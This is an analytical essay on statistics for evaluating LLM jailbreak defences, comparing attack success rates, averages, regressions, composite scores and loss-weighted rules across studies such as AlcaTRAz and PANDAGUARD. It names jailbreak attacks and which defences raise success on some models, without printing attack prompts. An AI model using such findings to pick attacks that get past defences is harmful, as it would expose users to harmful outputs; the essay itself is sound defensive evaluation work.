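Luo and Han give good reasons for running the third and fourth steps on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, two older models that attacks break easily. The models' high ASR without a defence leaves a wide range in which to tell defences apart, and both were cheap enough to run hundreds of cells. In pilot runs on the most advanced commercial models, ASR was close to zero even without a defence. Providers may also tighten the filters on an account that keeps sending harmful prompts, which would make later runs differ from earlier ones.

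This choice is sensible for comparing defences that work, because two good defences look identical on a model that already refuses everything. But it also leaves almost no room for a regression, because undefended ASR ranges from 91% to 100% across the ten cells and is 100% in four of them. If a defence had made every attack succeed on every goal, its score would have been −4.4% (own calculation). The lack of a lower limit therefore does no harm in CASCADE's main tests, but it could do a lot of harm if someone used the formula on robust models.

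In the third step, 12 of the 330 defended cells are above baseline (own count), whereas the audit found 11 in 30. The difference is weak evidence of which set of defences is safer, because most of CASCADE's defences are gates and its baselines are close to the ceiling. Eleven of the 12 rises are under ReNeLLM, which has some of the lowest baselines and uses prompts generated by a language model. Five of the 12 are behind gates and range from one to three points, which gives a rough idea of the noise. In-Context Defense's six-point rise is larger, but it amounts to only six goals.

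The high rates on Vicuna are also partly due to the number of tries. With 80 tries per goal, plain requests without a jailbreak succeeded for 98% of the goals, compared with 91% for ReNeLLM. On Vicuna, a defence has to block many answers that the model would give without a jailbreak.

Earlier steps removed other cases where a regression might have appeared. Luo and Han dropped all three persona attacks because their ASR on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 was only 0% or 1%, lower than that of plain requests. They would therefore have missed a defence that made either model vulnerable to personas, and role-play made up much of the audit's prompt collection. SmoothLLM, which caused the audit's largest rise, failed CASCADE's answer-quality test, so Luo and Han have no attack results for it.

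CASCADE acknowledges that it chose its attacks using undefended models and may have missed some that exploit a particular defence. It argues that choosing attacks for each defence could look like cherry-picking, and that testing every attack against every defence would take too many resources. A less demanding addition would be to run each shortlisted defence on one or two robust models and count the new successes, without calculating any percentage.

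### Ranking the audit's defences in three ways

The audit is a good test of different averages because its defences lowered ASR on some models and raised it on others. The table ranks its five single-turn defences by mean ASR over the six models, by ASR on the worst model and by the largest regression on any model. We calculated the ranks, shown in brackets, from the audit's published figures.

| Defence | Mean ASR | ASR on the worst model | Largest regression |
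|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | 10.7% (1) | 36% (1) | +12 points (4) |
| Perplexity filter | 11.5% (2) | 52% (4) | +5 points (1) |
| Erase-and-Check | 13.2% (3) | 43% (2) | +11 points (3) |
| SmoothLLM | 15.2% (4) | 49% (3) | +14 points (5) |
| Semantic Smoothing | 16.0% (5) | 62.5% (5) | +8 points (2) |
| No defence | 13.3% | 56% | 0 |

Self-Denoised Smoothing ranks first of the five defences on the mean and on the worst model, but fourth on the largest regression. SmoothLLM does worse than no defence on the mean but better on the worst model. Semantic Smoothing ranks last on the mean and on the worst model but second on the largest regression, because it made several models slightly worse and none much worse.

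Mean ASR estimates how often attacks succeed on a model picked at random from those tested. It hides a rise in ASR on some models if falls on others outweigh it. It is also less precise than a ranking suggests. Self-Denoised Smoothing ranks first, but the 95% interval for the change in mean ASR under it runs from a fall of 5.7 points to a rise of 0.4 (own calculation), so its rank is weak evidence that it is better than using no defence.

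Worst-model ASR is the rate for the least protected model. It would suit a company that offers several models and promises that none will exceed a certain rate. Like the maximum over attacks, it depends only on the highest value. Granite is the worst undefended model at 56%, so any other model could rise to just under 56% without changing the figure. Under Self-Denoised Smoothing, Phi-4 regresses and becomes the worst model, but worst-model ASR still improves by 20 points.

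The largest regression estimates how much someone could lose by turning the defence on without testing it on their own model. It leaves out smaller regressions and all gains, so no defence can score better than using no defence. It also tends to be too high. If the evaluator reran the audit's six models without a defence, and the four resistant ones stayed at zero, the largest "regression" would average about 4.5 points, close to the perplexity filter's five (own calculation).

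No formula can determine which column matters. For a decision about many models, the mean ASR and the largest regression together are more informative than either alone, provided that the table they are computed from is available.

### A mean over 49 models

Averaging over more models gives a more precise figure, but it also makes a single model's result easier to miss. *PANDAGUARD* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested nine defences on 49 models against 19 attack methods and concluded that every defence reduces ASR. This is true of the averages over all models, although the perplexity filter's reduction disappears when rounded to a whole percentage point.

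CASCADE's chart of results by model is less uniform. In its rounded figures, 41 of the 441 combinations of model and defence have a higher ASR than the undefended model (own count). SmoothLLM lowers the average ASR from 12% to 9%, but the average doesn't show the increases on Gemini 2.0 models. ASR rises from 11% to 19% on Flash, and by five percentage points each on Pro and Flash-Lite.

Some of the 41 rises probably have other causes (own inference), since ten of them occur under the perplexity filter, which is a gate. One of those ten is a rise from 9% to 20% on a version of DeepSeek-V3.

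Shen and colleagues also average over the models for each attack, which shows different regressions. A defence based on in-context learning lowers the overall average ASR from 12% to 10% but raises the average against two persona prompts from 15% to 19%. An evaluator testing defences on several models and attacks can average over either the models or the attacks, and each choice hides regressions that the other can show. Publishing both sets of averages takes little space, but a rise confined to one attack on one model may still not show up in either.

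Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the study's most resistant model, has a very small baseline. Its ASR is 0.3% undefended and averages 0.5% across the defences, a rise of about two thirds, or one more success in 500 attempts. This is an exception to Shen and colleagues' statement that defences consistently cut ASR by a third to a half, but it is too small to matter much.

### Equal weight for models or for prompts

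A mean over M models can give every model or every prompt the same weight:

per-model mean = (1 / M) × Σ ASR_m

pooled rate = (successes on all models) / (prompts sent to all models)

The pooled rate and the per-model average agree when every model receives the same number of prompts. The audit planned for equal numbers, but 43 failed runs under Self-Denoised Smoothing made them unequal. If all the failures were on the four resistant models, the defence's pooled rate would be 11.49%, compared with a per-model average of 10.67%. Its lead over the perplexity filter, which is at 11.53%, would shrink from 0.86 to 0.04 percentage points (own calculation).

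Pooling can also give some settings more weight than intended. The audit has five times as many records for the perplexity filter as for SmoothLLM, so a pooled rate over all its single-turn defences would give the filter five times the weight. The pooled rate is about 13.0%, while the average over the 30 cells is 13.31% (own calculations). The undefended mean is 13.33%, so the defences as a group barely changed the cell average, even though the rate changed in 17 of the 30 cells.

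The per-model mean describes a model drawn at random from the study, and the pooled rate describes a prompt drawn at random from it. Neither describes an operator's users unless the test matches their traffic. An operator who serves several models can weight each one by its share of requests. If Phi-4 and Granite each handle half the requests, Phi-4's 12-point rise and Granite's 28-point fall under Self-Denoised Smoothing average to a fall of 8 points. If Phi-4 handles 90% of the requests, the average is a rise of 8 points. The average changes sign when Phi-4's share is 70% (own calculations).

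An average can hide a regression on a model with few users if it weights models by traffic, or on a model with many users if it weights them equally.

The set of models has to stay the same as well. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) averages the results for several defences over eight models, except for four attacks where it could use only five open-source models. A reader can still compare two defences against the same attack, because both averages cover the same models. But if a reader compares one of those four attacks with an attack averaged over all eight models, the result reflects the difference in models as well as the difference in attacks. If a defence fails mainly on commercial models, the five-model averages won't show it.

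### Ratios, geometric means and medians

An evaluator who wants a percentage but not the distortion from small baselines can average first and divide afterwards:

reduction in the mean = 1 − (Σ ASR′) / (Σ ASR)

If the cells have equal numbers of prompts, this is the share of successful attacks that the defence removed, after subtracting any new ones. For the two combinations on GPT-5.4-mini it gives 98.9% and 84.3% (own calculations), which fits the 3 and 44 remaining successes much better than 92.3% and 90.4% do. Cells with a zero baseline can stay in the sum as long as at least one other cell has a baseline above zero. However, cells with high baselines dominate, so a modest gain on a weak model can hide a new failure on a robust one.

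A geometric mean multiplies the ratios of defended to undefended ASR and takes the nth root:

G = (Π ASR′_i / ASR_i)^(1/n)

G estimates the typical factor by which a defence multiplies the success rate. Doubling one rate and halving another gives a G of 1, or no change, whereas the mean percentage reduction would show a 25% increase. In the invented example above, where the rates went from 80% to 20% and from 2% to 6%, G is 0.87, a fall of 13%.

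The geometric mean is unusable for many jailbreak results because they contain zeros. It is undefined if a baseline rate is zero, and a single defended rate of zero makes it zero, so the defence looks perfect even if other attacks still succeed. On each of the two newer models in CASCADE, all three combinations reduced at least one attack's success rate to zero. By the geometric mean, all six results would count as 100% reductions, including the one in which ReNeLLM still succeeded on 57% of the goals with Gemini.

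The table applies these summaries to the audit (own calculations). The mean percentage reduction and the geometric mean can use only Phi-4 and Granite. A negative reduction means attack success rose.

| Defence | Mean percentage reduction, two models | Geometric mean reduction, two models | Reduction in the mean, six models | Median ASR, six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 30.7% | 34.8% | 13.5% | 3.1% |
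| Erase-and-Check | 19.9% | 20.0% | 1.3% | 7.5% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | 0% | 13.4% | 20.0% | 0% |
| Semantic Smoothing | −22.5% | −22.0% | −20.0% | 0.8% |
| SmoothLLM | −22.9% | −17.7% | −13.8% | 2.0% |
| No defence | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Self-Denoised Smoothing scores the same as no defence under CASCADE's formula, because a rise of half on Phi-4 cancels a fall of half on Granite. The perplexity filter scores best, although its perplexity test never flagged a prompt. Erase-and-Check looks useful in the columns that exclude the four resistant models, but its benefit almost disappears when they are included.

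The median is the middle value, so one extreme result can't distort it. For In-Context Defense in CASCADE, the median percentage reduction over the ten cells is 0.5%, compared with a mean of 12.1% (own calculation). The median better describes the defence's effect in a typical cell, but it leaves out the attack that the defence almost eliminated.

The median's resistance to extremes is a drawback when the extreme is a regression. A median can stay the same while almost half the cells get worse. It can also hide a serious weakness that was there from the start. In the tests by Fang and colleagues, half of the attacks never succeeded on GPT-OSS-120B, so its median is close to zero despite Mousetrap's 82% success rate.

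In the audit, the undefended median ASR is zero even though Granite complied with more than half of the attacks. The median stays at zero under Self-Denoised Smoothing, so it doesn't reflect the changes on Phi-4 and Granite. Erase-and-Check has the highest median, 7.5%, because it raised ASR on three models that started at zero.

An evaluator who reports a median should say how it was calculated. For Erase-and-Check, the median ASR rises by 7.5 points, but the median of the six individual changes is a rise of only half a point (own calculations). The first figure is the difference between the undefended and defended medians, which may come from different models. The second is based on the change within each model, so it is a better guide to what happens when someone turns the defence on.

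## AlcaTRAz and the weighing of gains against losses

In an ordinary average, a one-point fall in attack success cancels a one-point rise. People choosing a defence may not weigh the two equally, and they also have to consider how it affects responses to harmless requests. *AlcaTRAz* combines safety and usefulness in one score, then counts how often each defence scores highest.

### A learned rule that inserts punctuation

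The AlcaTRAz defence inserts punctuation marks at fixed relative positions in a prompt, such as a third of the way through. At each position it puts the marks before a token, after it or on both sides. The words stay readable, and the designers expect the added marks to disrupt jailbreaks more than ordinary questions.

They found the rule by genetic programming. Their software started with 50 random rules, tested them on 230 prompts, and built the next generation by recombining and altering the best ones. After 105 generations it kept the rule with the highest fitness:

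fitness = −(sum of harmfulness scores) − 0.01 × (sum of relative increases in prompt length)

A judge model, Gemma 3 12B, gives each answer a harmfulness score from 0 for no help to 10 for full compliance. The fitness uses only the sum of these scores, so a rule that moves one answer from 0 to 5 and another from 10 to 5 scores the same as a rule that changes neither. The search therefore does not specifically penalise new failures.

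The team tested the rule on 33 open-weight models with 1,120 harmful requests, both plain and under 22 attacks. The mean score fell from 6.65 to 4.48, and the share of answers scoring 8 to 10 fell from 49.8% to 26.9%. The median fell in 21 of the 23 conditions, from 9 to 2 for a cipher attack but only from 10 to 8 for an attack that optimises its text by random search.

Each of these medians pools about 37,000 answers from all 33 models (own calculation), so it can fall even if scores rise on several models. *AlcaTRAz* mentions rare cases in which only the undefended model refused, but gives no count. Some of the improvement may be specific to the judge, since the same model guided the search and graded the test.

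### Adding safety and usefulness

Let H be the mean score on harmful requests and U the mean score on harmless questions, where 10 is a full answer. With 0 for no defence and D for the defended model, the composite score is

S = (H₀ − H_D) + (U_D − U₀)

Both terms have a weight of 1. *AlcaTRAz* calls this a reporting convention and does not claim that safety and usefulness matter equally in every deployment.

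The study compares the new defence with three others. RA-LLM drops random tokens from the prompt, Llama Guard classifies prompts and answers, and Goal Prioritization adds a system prompt that puts safety before helpfulness. The table gives S for each (own calculations from the published averages).

| Defence | Safety gain | Change in usefulness | S | Answers scoring 8–10 | Cells won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
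| No defence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 49.8% | Not entered |
| AlcaTRAz | +2.17 | −0.27 | +1.90 | 26.9% | 73.4% |
| RA-LLM | +1.13 | −0.34 | +0.79 | 52.7% | 23.5% |
| Llama Guard | +5.35 | −7.52 | −2.17 | 6.0% | 0.1% |
| Goal Prioritization | +0.67 | −2.92 | −2.25 | 54.8% | 3.0% |

AlcaTRAz beats RA-LLM and Goal Prioritization on both safety and usefulness, so it ranks above them however the two are weighted. But Llama Guard ranks first if a point of usefulness counts for less than about 0.44 points of safety (own calculation).

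However, Llama Guard's loss of usefulness is suspiciously large. Llama Guard cut the mean score on short, everyday questions from 8.62 to 1.10, but in a separate study, a LlamaGuard model blocked only 0.4% of harmless prompts. The AlcaTRAz team warns that its result may depend on thresholds and implementation.

S also gives attacks and harmless questions equal weight, although attacks are normally a small part of traffic. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are attacks, in the same mix as in the test. Over those 1,000 requests, AlcaTRAz would reduce harmful compliance by about 22 points and usefulness by about 267 points. To justify the defence, an operator would have to give a point of harm about 12 times the weight of a point of usefulness (own calculation). That may well be reasonable for weapon instructions, but readers can't tell from S that such a judgement is needed.

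A composite score can also hide a regression. RA-LLM has a positive S even though the share of answers scoring 8 to 10 rises by 2.9 points. The mean score still falls because many partial answers become refusals, which raises the share scoring 0 to 2 from 6.1% to 40.2%. An evaluator who counted only scores of 8 or more as successful attacks would report that both RA-LLM and Goal Prioritization made the models less safe.

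### What a share of cells won can show

In its headline result, AlcaTRAz had the highest S in 73.4% of the combinations of model and attack. The published shares match 557, 178, 23 and 1 wins out of 759 cells, or 33 models times 23 conditions, so the map probably includes plain requests as well as the 22 attacks (own calculation).

A defence wins a cell if its S is the highest of the four. The four don't include the undefended model, whose S is always zero, so a defence can win with a negative score if the other three score even lower. AlcaTRAz is better than no defence on average, but the 73.4% doesn't show in how many cells it is better.

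The size of a win doesn't matter either, so a lead of 0.01 points counts the same as a lead of five. Goal Prioritization won 23 cells and Llama Guard won one, although Goal Prioritization has the lower average S. It must have done relatively well in a few cells and badly in many others.

AlcaTRAz's share of wins also depends on which other defences are included in the comparison. The team left out SmoothLLM because its character edits would have made it a near-variant of AlcaTRAz. If someone added a near-copy that narrowly beat AlcaTRAz in half of the cells it now wins, AlcaTRAz's share would drop to about 37%, even though it would protect each model as well as before (own calculation).

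The evaluator can make such a map useful for finding regressions by adding the undefended model as a fifth competitor. The table should then give each defence's share of wins, the share of cells in which it beats the undefended model, and its largest loss.

### Choosing a defence for each model

If the best defence differs between models, an operator can choose one for each. Testing every defence on every model takes a lot of work, so Helm and colleagues looked for a way to choose a defence for an untested model based on models that had already been tested.

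The AlcaTRAz defence is a single worked example, an attack and a refusal, placed in front of the user's prompt. AlcaTRAz chooses it from a collection of 220 such examples. For each of 23 development models, it runs 99 attacks with every example and keeps the example that gives the lowest attack success rate (ASR).

To choose an example for a new model, they send it a set of probe prompts and convert the answers into vectors that represent their meaning. They compare the average vectors with those of the development models and copy the defence from the nearest one. Even harmless probes can give a useful picture of how a model behaves.

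The team compared this rule with copying from a random development model of the same provider, on 30 models for which both were possible.

| Judge | ASR reduction, nearest model | ASR reduction, same provider | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 32.7 points | 28.6 points | 0.004 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.1 points | 21.2 points | 0.04 |

The nearest-model rule did better on 14 models and worse on 8, with 8 ties, when scored by the keyword judge. Its median win was 8.7 points and its median loss was 0.8, so the share of models won understates its advantage. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the average advantage shrinks to less than one point.

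The results give little reason to choose a defence for each model rather than use one good defence for all of them. On the 15 models that received every development model's defence, the best single example reduced ASR by 28.2 points and the nearest-model rule reduced it by 27.6, according to the keyword judge. Both reduced it by 15.0 points according to GPT-4o-mini. An operator could not have known to choose the best example, because Helm and colleagues identified it only after seeing the results on those models, but the rule gives almost the same benefit without that knowledge.

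On attacks not used for tuning, the development models' own optimised examples reduced harmful compliance about as much as they reduced compliance with harmless prompts. The difference was +2 points by the keyword judge and −2 by the other, over 11 models. Under a score like S with equal weights, these defences would have roughly no net value.

Their rule also assigns a defence to every model, including models that would be safer without one. Adding "no defence" to the options would avoid this. In the audit by Pratap and colleagues, choosing the option with the lowest ASR for each model from the five single-turn defences and no defence gives a mean of 6.5%, compared with 10.7% for the best single defence (own calculation). No model is above its baseline, but only because the same data are used to choose each option and to measure its ASR. Phi-4's contribution to the mean, for example, comes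 from the perplexity filter's unexplained 11%. A fair estimate requires testing the chosen options on new prompts.

### Weights for traffic and severity

An operator who cannot avoid every regression has to decide how much each one matters. Two obvious weights are how often people attempt an attack and how bad a successful one would be. For cells i, the weighted change is

weighted change = Σ w_i × v_i × Δ_i

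where w is the cell's share of expected attacks, v is the severity of the harmful output, and Δ is the change in ASR.

Logs can help in choosing w, but attackers will switch to whatever works once the defence is on. Values based on past traffic therefore tend to understate the harm from a regression and overstate the benefit of a gain (own inference).

The severity of an answer has to be judged separately from how fully the model complied. A score of 10 on AlcaTRAz's scale could mean a complete insult or a complete weapon recipe. A defence that prevents 20 successful requests for insults but newly allows two for weapons does more harm than good if a weapon answer is judged more than ten times as bad as an insult.

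OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3 Instant, a chat model, shows how much these weights matter. The card compares safety scores for successive models by category. It does not test an added jailbreak defence, but it raises the same problem of weighing gains against losses. The table converts the scores to percentages of unsafe answers (own calculations).

| Category | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | Change from 5.2 to 5.3 |
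|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 3.8 | 3.5 | 7.4 | +3.9 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 34.4 | 16.8 | 7.9 | −8.9 |
| Self-harm | 12.6 | 7.7 | 10.5 | +2.8 |
| Biology | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sexual content | 7.0 | 7.4 | 13.4 | +6.0 |
| Extremism | 0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | −0.2 |
| Hate | 4.1 | 14.9 | 13.2 | −1.7 |
| Graphic violence | 11.1 | 14.8 | 21.9 | +7.1 |
| Mean of the categories | 9.1 | 8.4 | 9.5 | +1.1 |

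OpenAI states that, on average, the new model performs better than GPT-5.1 Instant and worse than GPT-5.2 Instant. If each category gets equal weight, the new model is slightly worse than both. I infer that OpenAI weighted the categories differently or also included other tests in the average.

OpenAI names the regressions on sexual content and self-harm, and describes those on graphic violence and violent illicit behaviour as having low statistical significance. It also cautions that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. According to OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, the test set consists of conversations modelled on difficult cases from real use, because models were close to the maximum score on older tests. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI also warned the results could change after launch.

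Whether the gain on nonviolent illicit behaviour makes up for the losses also depends on how severe an unsafe answer is in each category. Compared with GPT-5.2 Instant, the gains total 10.8 points and the losses 19.8. They balance if an unsafe answer about nonviolent illicit behaviour counts about twice as much as one in any other category (own calculation).

### A net score with a weight on losses

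A decision-maker may also want to count losses more heavily than gains simply because they are losses. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021), a precedent in machine learning, studies when to replace an old model's prediction with a new one and uses a cost ratio to control how many correct predictions become wrong. In its tests, raising that ratio limited new errors without reducing final accuracy.

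For jailbreak defences, this reference defines a net score:

net score = total gains − λ × total losses

Total gains are the points by which ASR fell, added over the cells where it fell. Total losses are the points by which it rose, added over the cells where it rose. The loss weight λ is the number of points of gain needed to make up for one point of loss. No defence scores zero, and a defence breaks even when

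λ = total gains / total losses

The table applies the score to the five single-turn defences in the audit by Pratap and colleagues, with each model counting equally (own calculations).

| Defence | Gains | Losses | Net, λ = 1 | Net, λ = 2 | Net, λ = 3 | Break-even λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | 28 | 12 | +16 | +4 | −8 | 2.3 |
| Perplexity filter | 17 | 6.2 | +10.8 | +4.6 | −1.6 | 2.7 |
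| Erase-and-Check | 17 | 16 | +1 | −15 | −31 | 1.1 |
| SmoothLLM | 7 | 18 | −11 | −29 | −47 | 0.4 |
| Semantic Smoothing | 0 | 16 | −16 | −32 | −48 | 0 |

When λ is 1, the net score divided by six equals the fall in mean ASR. SmoothLLM is worth installing only if a point of loss counts less than half as much as a point of gain. Erase-and-Check stops being worthwhile once losses count slightly more than gains. Self-Denoised Smoothing is still worthwhile when losses count double.

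When λ is above about 1.9, the perplexity filter replaces Self-Denoised Smoothing in first place. The filter's perplexity test never flagged a prompt, so the changes in its results come partly from noise or faulty software, yet a rule meant to reward caution selects it. Above 2.7, every defence scores below zero and the rule selects none.

The break-even values are also imprecise. Phi-4's measured rise under Self-Denoised Smoothing was 12 points, but a true rise of 5 or 20 points would also fit the data. The break-even λ would be 5.6 for a 5-point rise and 1.4 for a 20-point rise (own calculation).

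Setting λ above 1 also biases the net score against any defence tested on few prompts. Suppose a defence has no effect, the four resistant models stay at zero, and random variation moves Phi-4 and Granite up or down. Expected gains and losses are then equal, at about 5 points each. The net score averages zero when λ is 1, about −5 when λ is 2 and about −10 when λ is 3 (own calculation). An evaluator can correct for this by scoring a second undefended run the same way and using that score as the zero point, averaged over several reruns if possible.

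### Whether a new failure is worse than an equal gain

Much of the case for a λ above 1 depends on what people expect from a system that used to work. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* gives the example of a malware detector that stops recognising a program it used to catch. The new version may catch more malware overall, but customers who relied on the old one are now exposed to a program they had reason to think was blocked. Similarly, a DeepSeek operator who saw the model refuse all 100 attacks might have decided that it needed no output filter.

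A new failure can also be harder to notice, because operators tend to monitor known weaknesses and a regression appears where the undefended system did better. Attackers need only one attack that works, so they can concentrate on the new weakness while the gains elsewhere protect against attacks they no longer try.

The main argument against giving new failures a higher weight is that a harmful answer does its victims no less harm when the failure is an old one. On Phi-4, the published rates correspond to 80 successful attacks across the audit's 600 single-turn prompts without a defence and 64 with Self-Denoised Smoothing. Rejecting the defence, as the net score would require with λ at 3, means accepting 16 more harmful answers overall to avoid 12 new ones (own calculation).

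A λ above 1 also makes the decision depend on whether the defence is already installed. Installing Self-Denoised Smoothing lowers ASR by 28 points on Granite and raises it by 12 on Phi-4, so with λ at 3 it scores −8. Removing it reverses those changes and scores −72. An operator following the rule would therefore not install the defence, but would not remove it if it were already running, although the two sets of success rates are the same in both cases (own calculation). Some preference for the existing system is reasonable when switching is costly or customers have adapted to it, but it is otherwise hard to justify.

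A compromise is to count all harmful answers equally, then add any further harm that a new failure causes, such as lost monitoring or a broken promise to customers. The decision-maker then has to name that harm instead of including it in a general λ.

Developers can sometimes avoid the trade-off by building a penalty for new failures into the defence. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* adds a term to the training objective that keeps the new model close to the old one on attacks the old one resisted. In its image-classification tests, this reduced new failures while improving accuracy and robustness. *MUSCLE* reports a similar result for language-model updates, which produced fewer newly wrong answers and kept most of the performance gain. AlcaTRAz's search could do something similar by giving extra weight to prompts that the undefended model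 refuses (own suggestion).

### Rules that limit regressions

A decision-maker may prefer to limit losses rather than weigh them against gains. Under the strictest limit, a defence is acceptable only if no cell is above its baseline. All five single-turn defences in the audit fail this test.

Random variation makes the rule stricter than it appears. If a defence has no effect on a model that complies with some attacks and refuses others, a second run will show a rise nearly half the time. Such a defence would pass on two of these models slightly more than a quarter of the time, and on ten less than 1% of the time (own calculation). The more cells an evaluator tests, the more likely the rule is to reject a good defence, which gives developers a reason to test fewer.

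Rejecting a defence only for a statistically significant rise creates the opposite problem. After correction for 30 tests, only Erase-and-Check would fail in the audit. A developer could get almost any defence accepted by testing it on so few prompts that no rise reaches significance.

A margin rule deals with both problems by requiring evidence that any regression is small. The evaluator states in advance the largest acceptable rise, say 5 points, and accepts the defence only if the upper end of the 95% interval for the change is below that margin in every cell. Medical researchers use the same logic to test whether a cheaper treatment is at most slightly worse than the standard one.

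The audit is too small for a 5-point margin. The table shows four of its cells (own calculations).

| Cell | Change | Upper end of 95% interval | Within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, SmoothLLM | 0 | +3.7 | Yes |
| Phi-4, Erase-and-Check | −4 | +7.5 | No |
| Gemma, perplexity filter | +5 | +11.2 | No |
| Phi-4, Self-Denoised Smoothing | +12 | +24.5 | No |

Phi-4 fails the margin rule under Erase-and-Check even though its ASR fell, because 100 prompts are too few to rule out a rise of more than 5 points. If a defence truly has no effect on a model with a 24% baseline, ruling out such a rise with 80% power takes about 1,140 prompts per condition in an unpaired test, or about 470 in a paired test where 15% of the prompts change outcome (own calculations). A margin rule, unlike a significance rule, therefore gives developers a reason to run more prompts.

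The margin can differ between models and types of harm. A 5-point rise in attack success would take Granite from 56% to 61% and OLMo from 0% to 5%. An operator might allow 5 points for mild insults and half a point for weapons, but the weapons test would then require far more prompts.

A rule can also set the limit on overall performance instead, requiring a certain level and then minimising new failures. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) sets this goal for classifier updates, asking for the fewest new errors among models that match the accuracy of a normal update. In the audit, a rule that requires a lower mean ASR than no defence and then picks the smallest total loss would choose the perplexity filter (own calculation). Like the net score, this rule treats the values in the noisy column as exact.

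### One deployer, or a recommendation to everyone

An operator who runs only Phi-4 cannot justify Self-Denoised Smoothing at any value of λ, because the defence brings no gains on that model to offset the loss. Loss weights matter to this operator only when results on Phi-4 differ between attack types, harms or groups of users. The operator can base the weights on their own logs, test the defence before installing it, and switch it off if it performs badly.

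A developer who recommends one defence to everyone has to weigh gains for some deployers against losses for others. If every deployer runs either Phi-4 or Granite, raising λ from 1 to 2 lowers the break-even share of Phi-4 users for Self-Denoised Smoothing from 70% to 54% (own calculation). The developer often doesn't know the real share, and the people who bear the loss did not choose to trade their safety for someone else's. Both are reasons to use a higher λ or a strict margin in a general recommendation.

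The break-even λ also depends on how many deployers test the defence themselves. If half of those who would suffer a regression discover it and leave the defence off, the losses halve and the break-even λ for Self-Denoised Smoothing doubles to about 4.7 (own calculation). A developer who ships the defence on by default should assume that few deployers will check. A developer who publishes every cell can replace the general recommendation with advice for each tested model, such as trying the defence on Granite and leaving it off on Phi-4.
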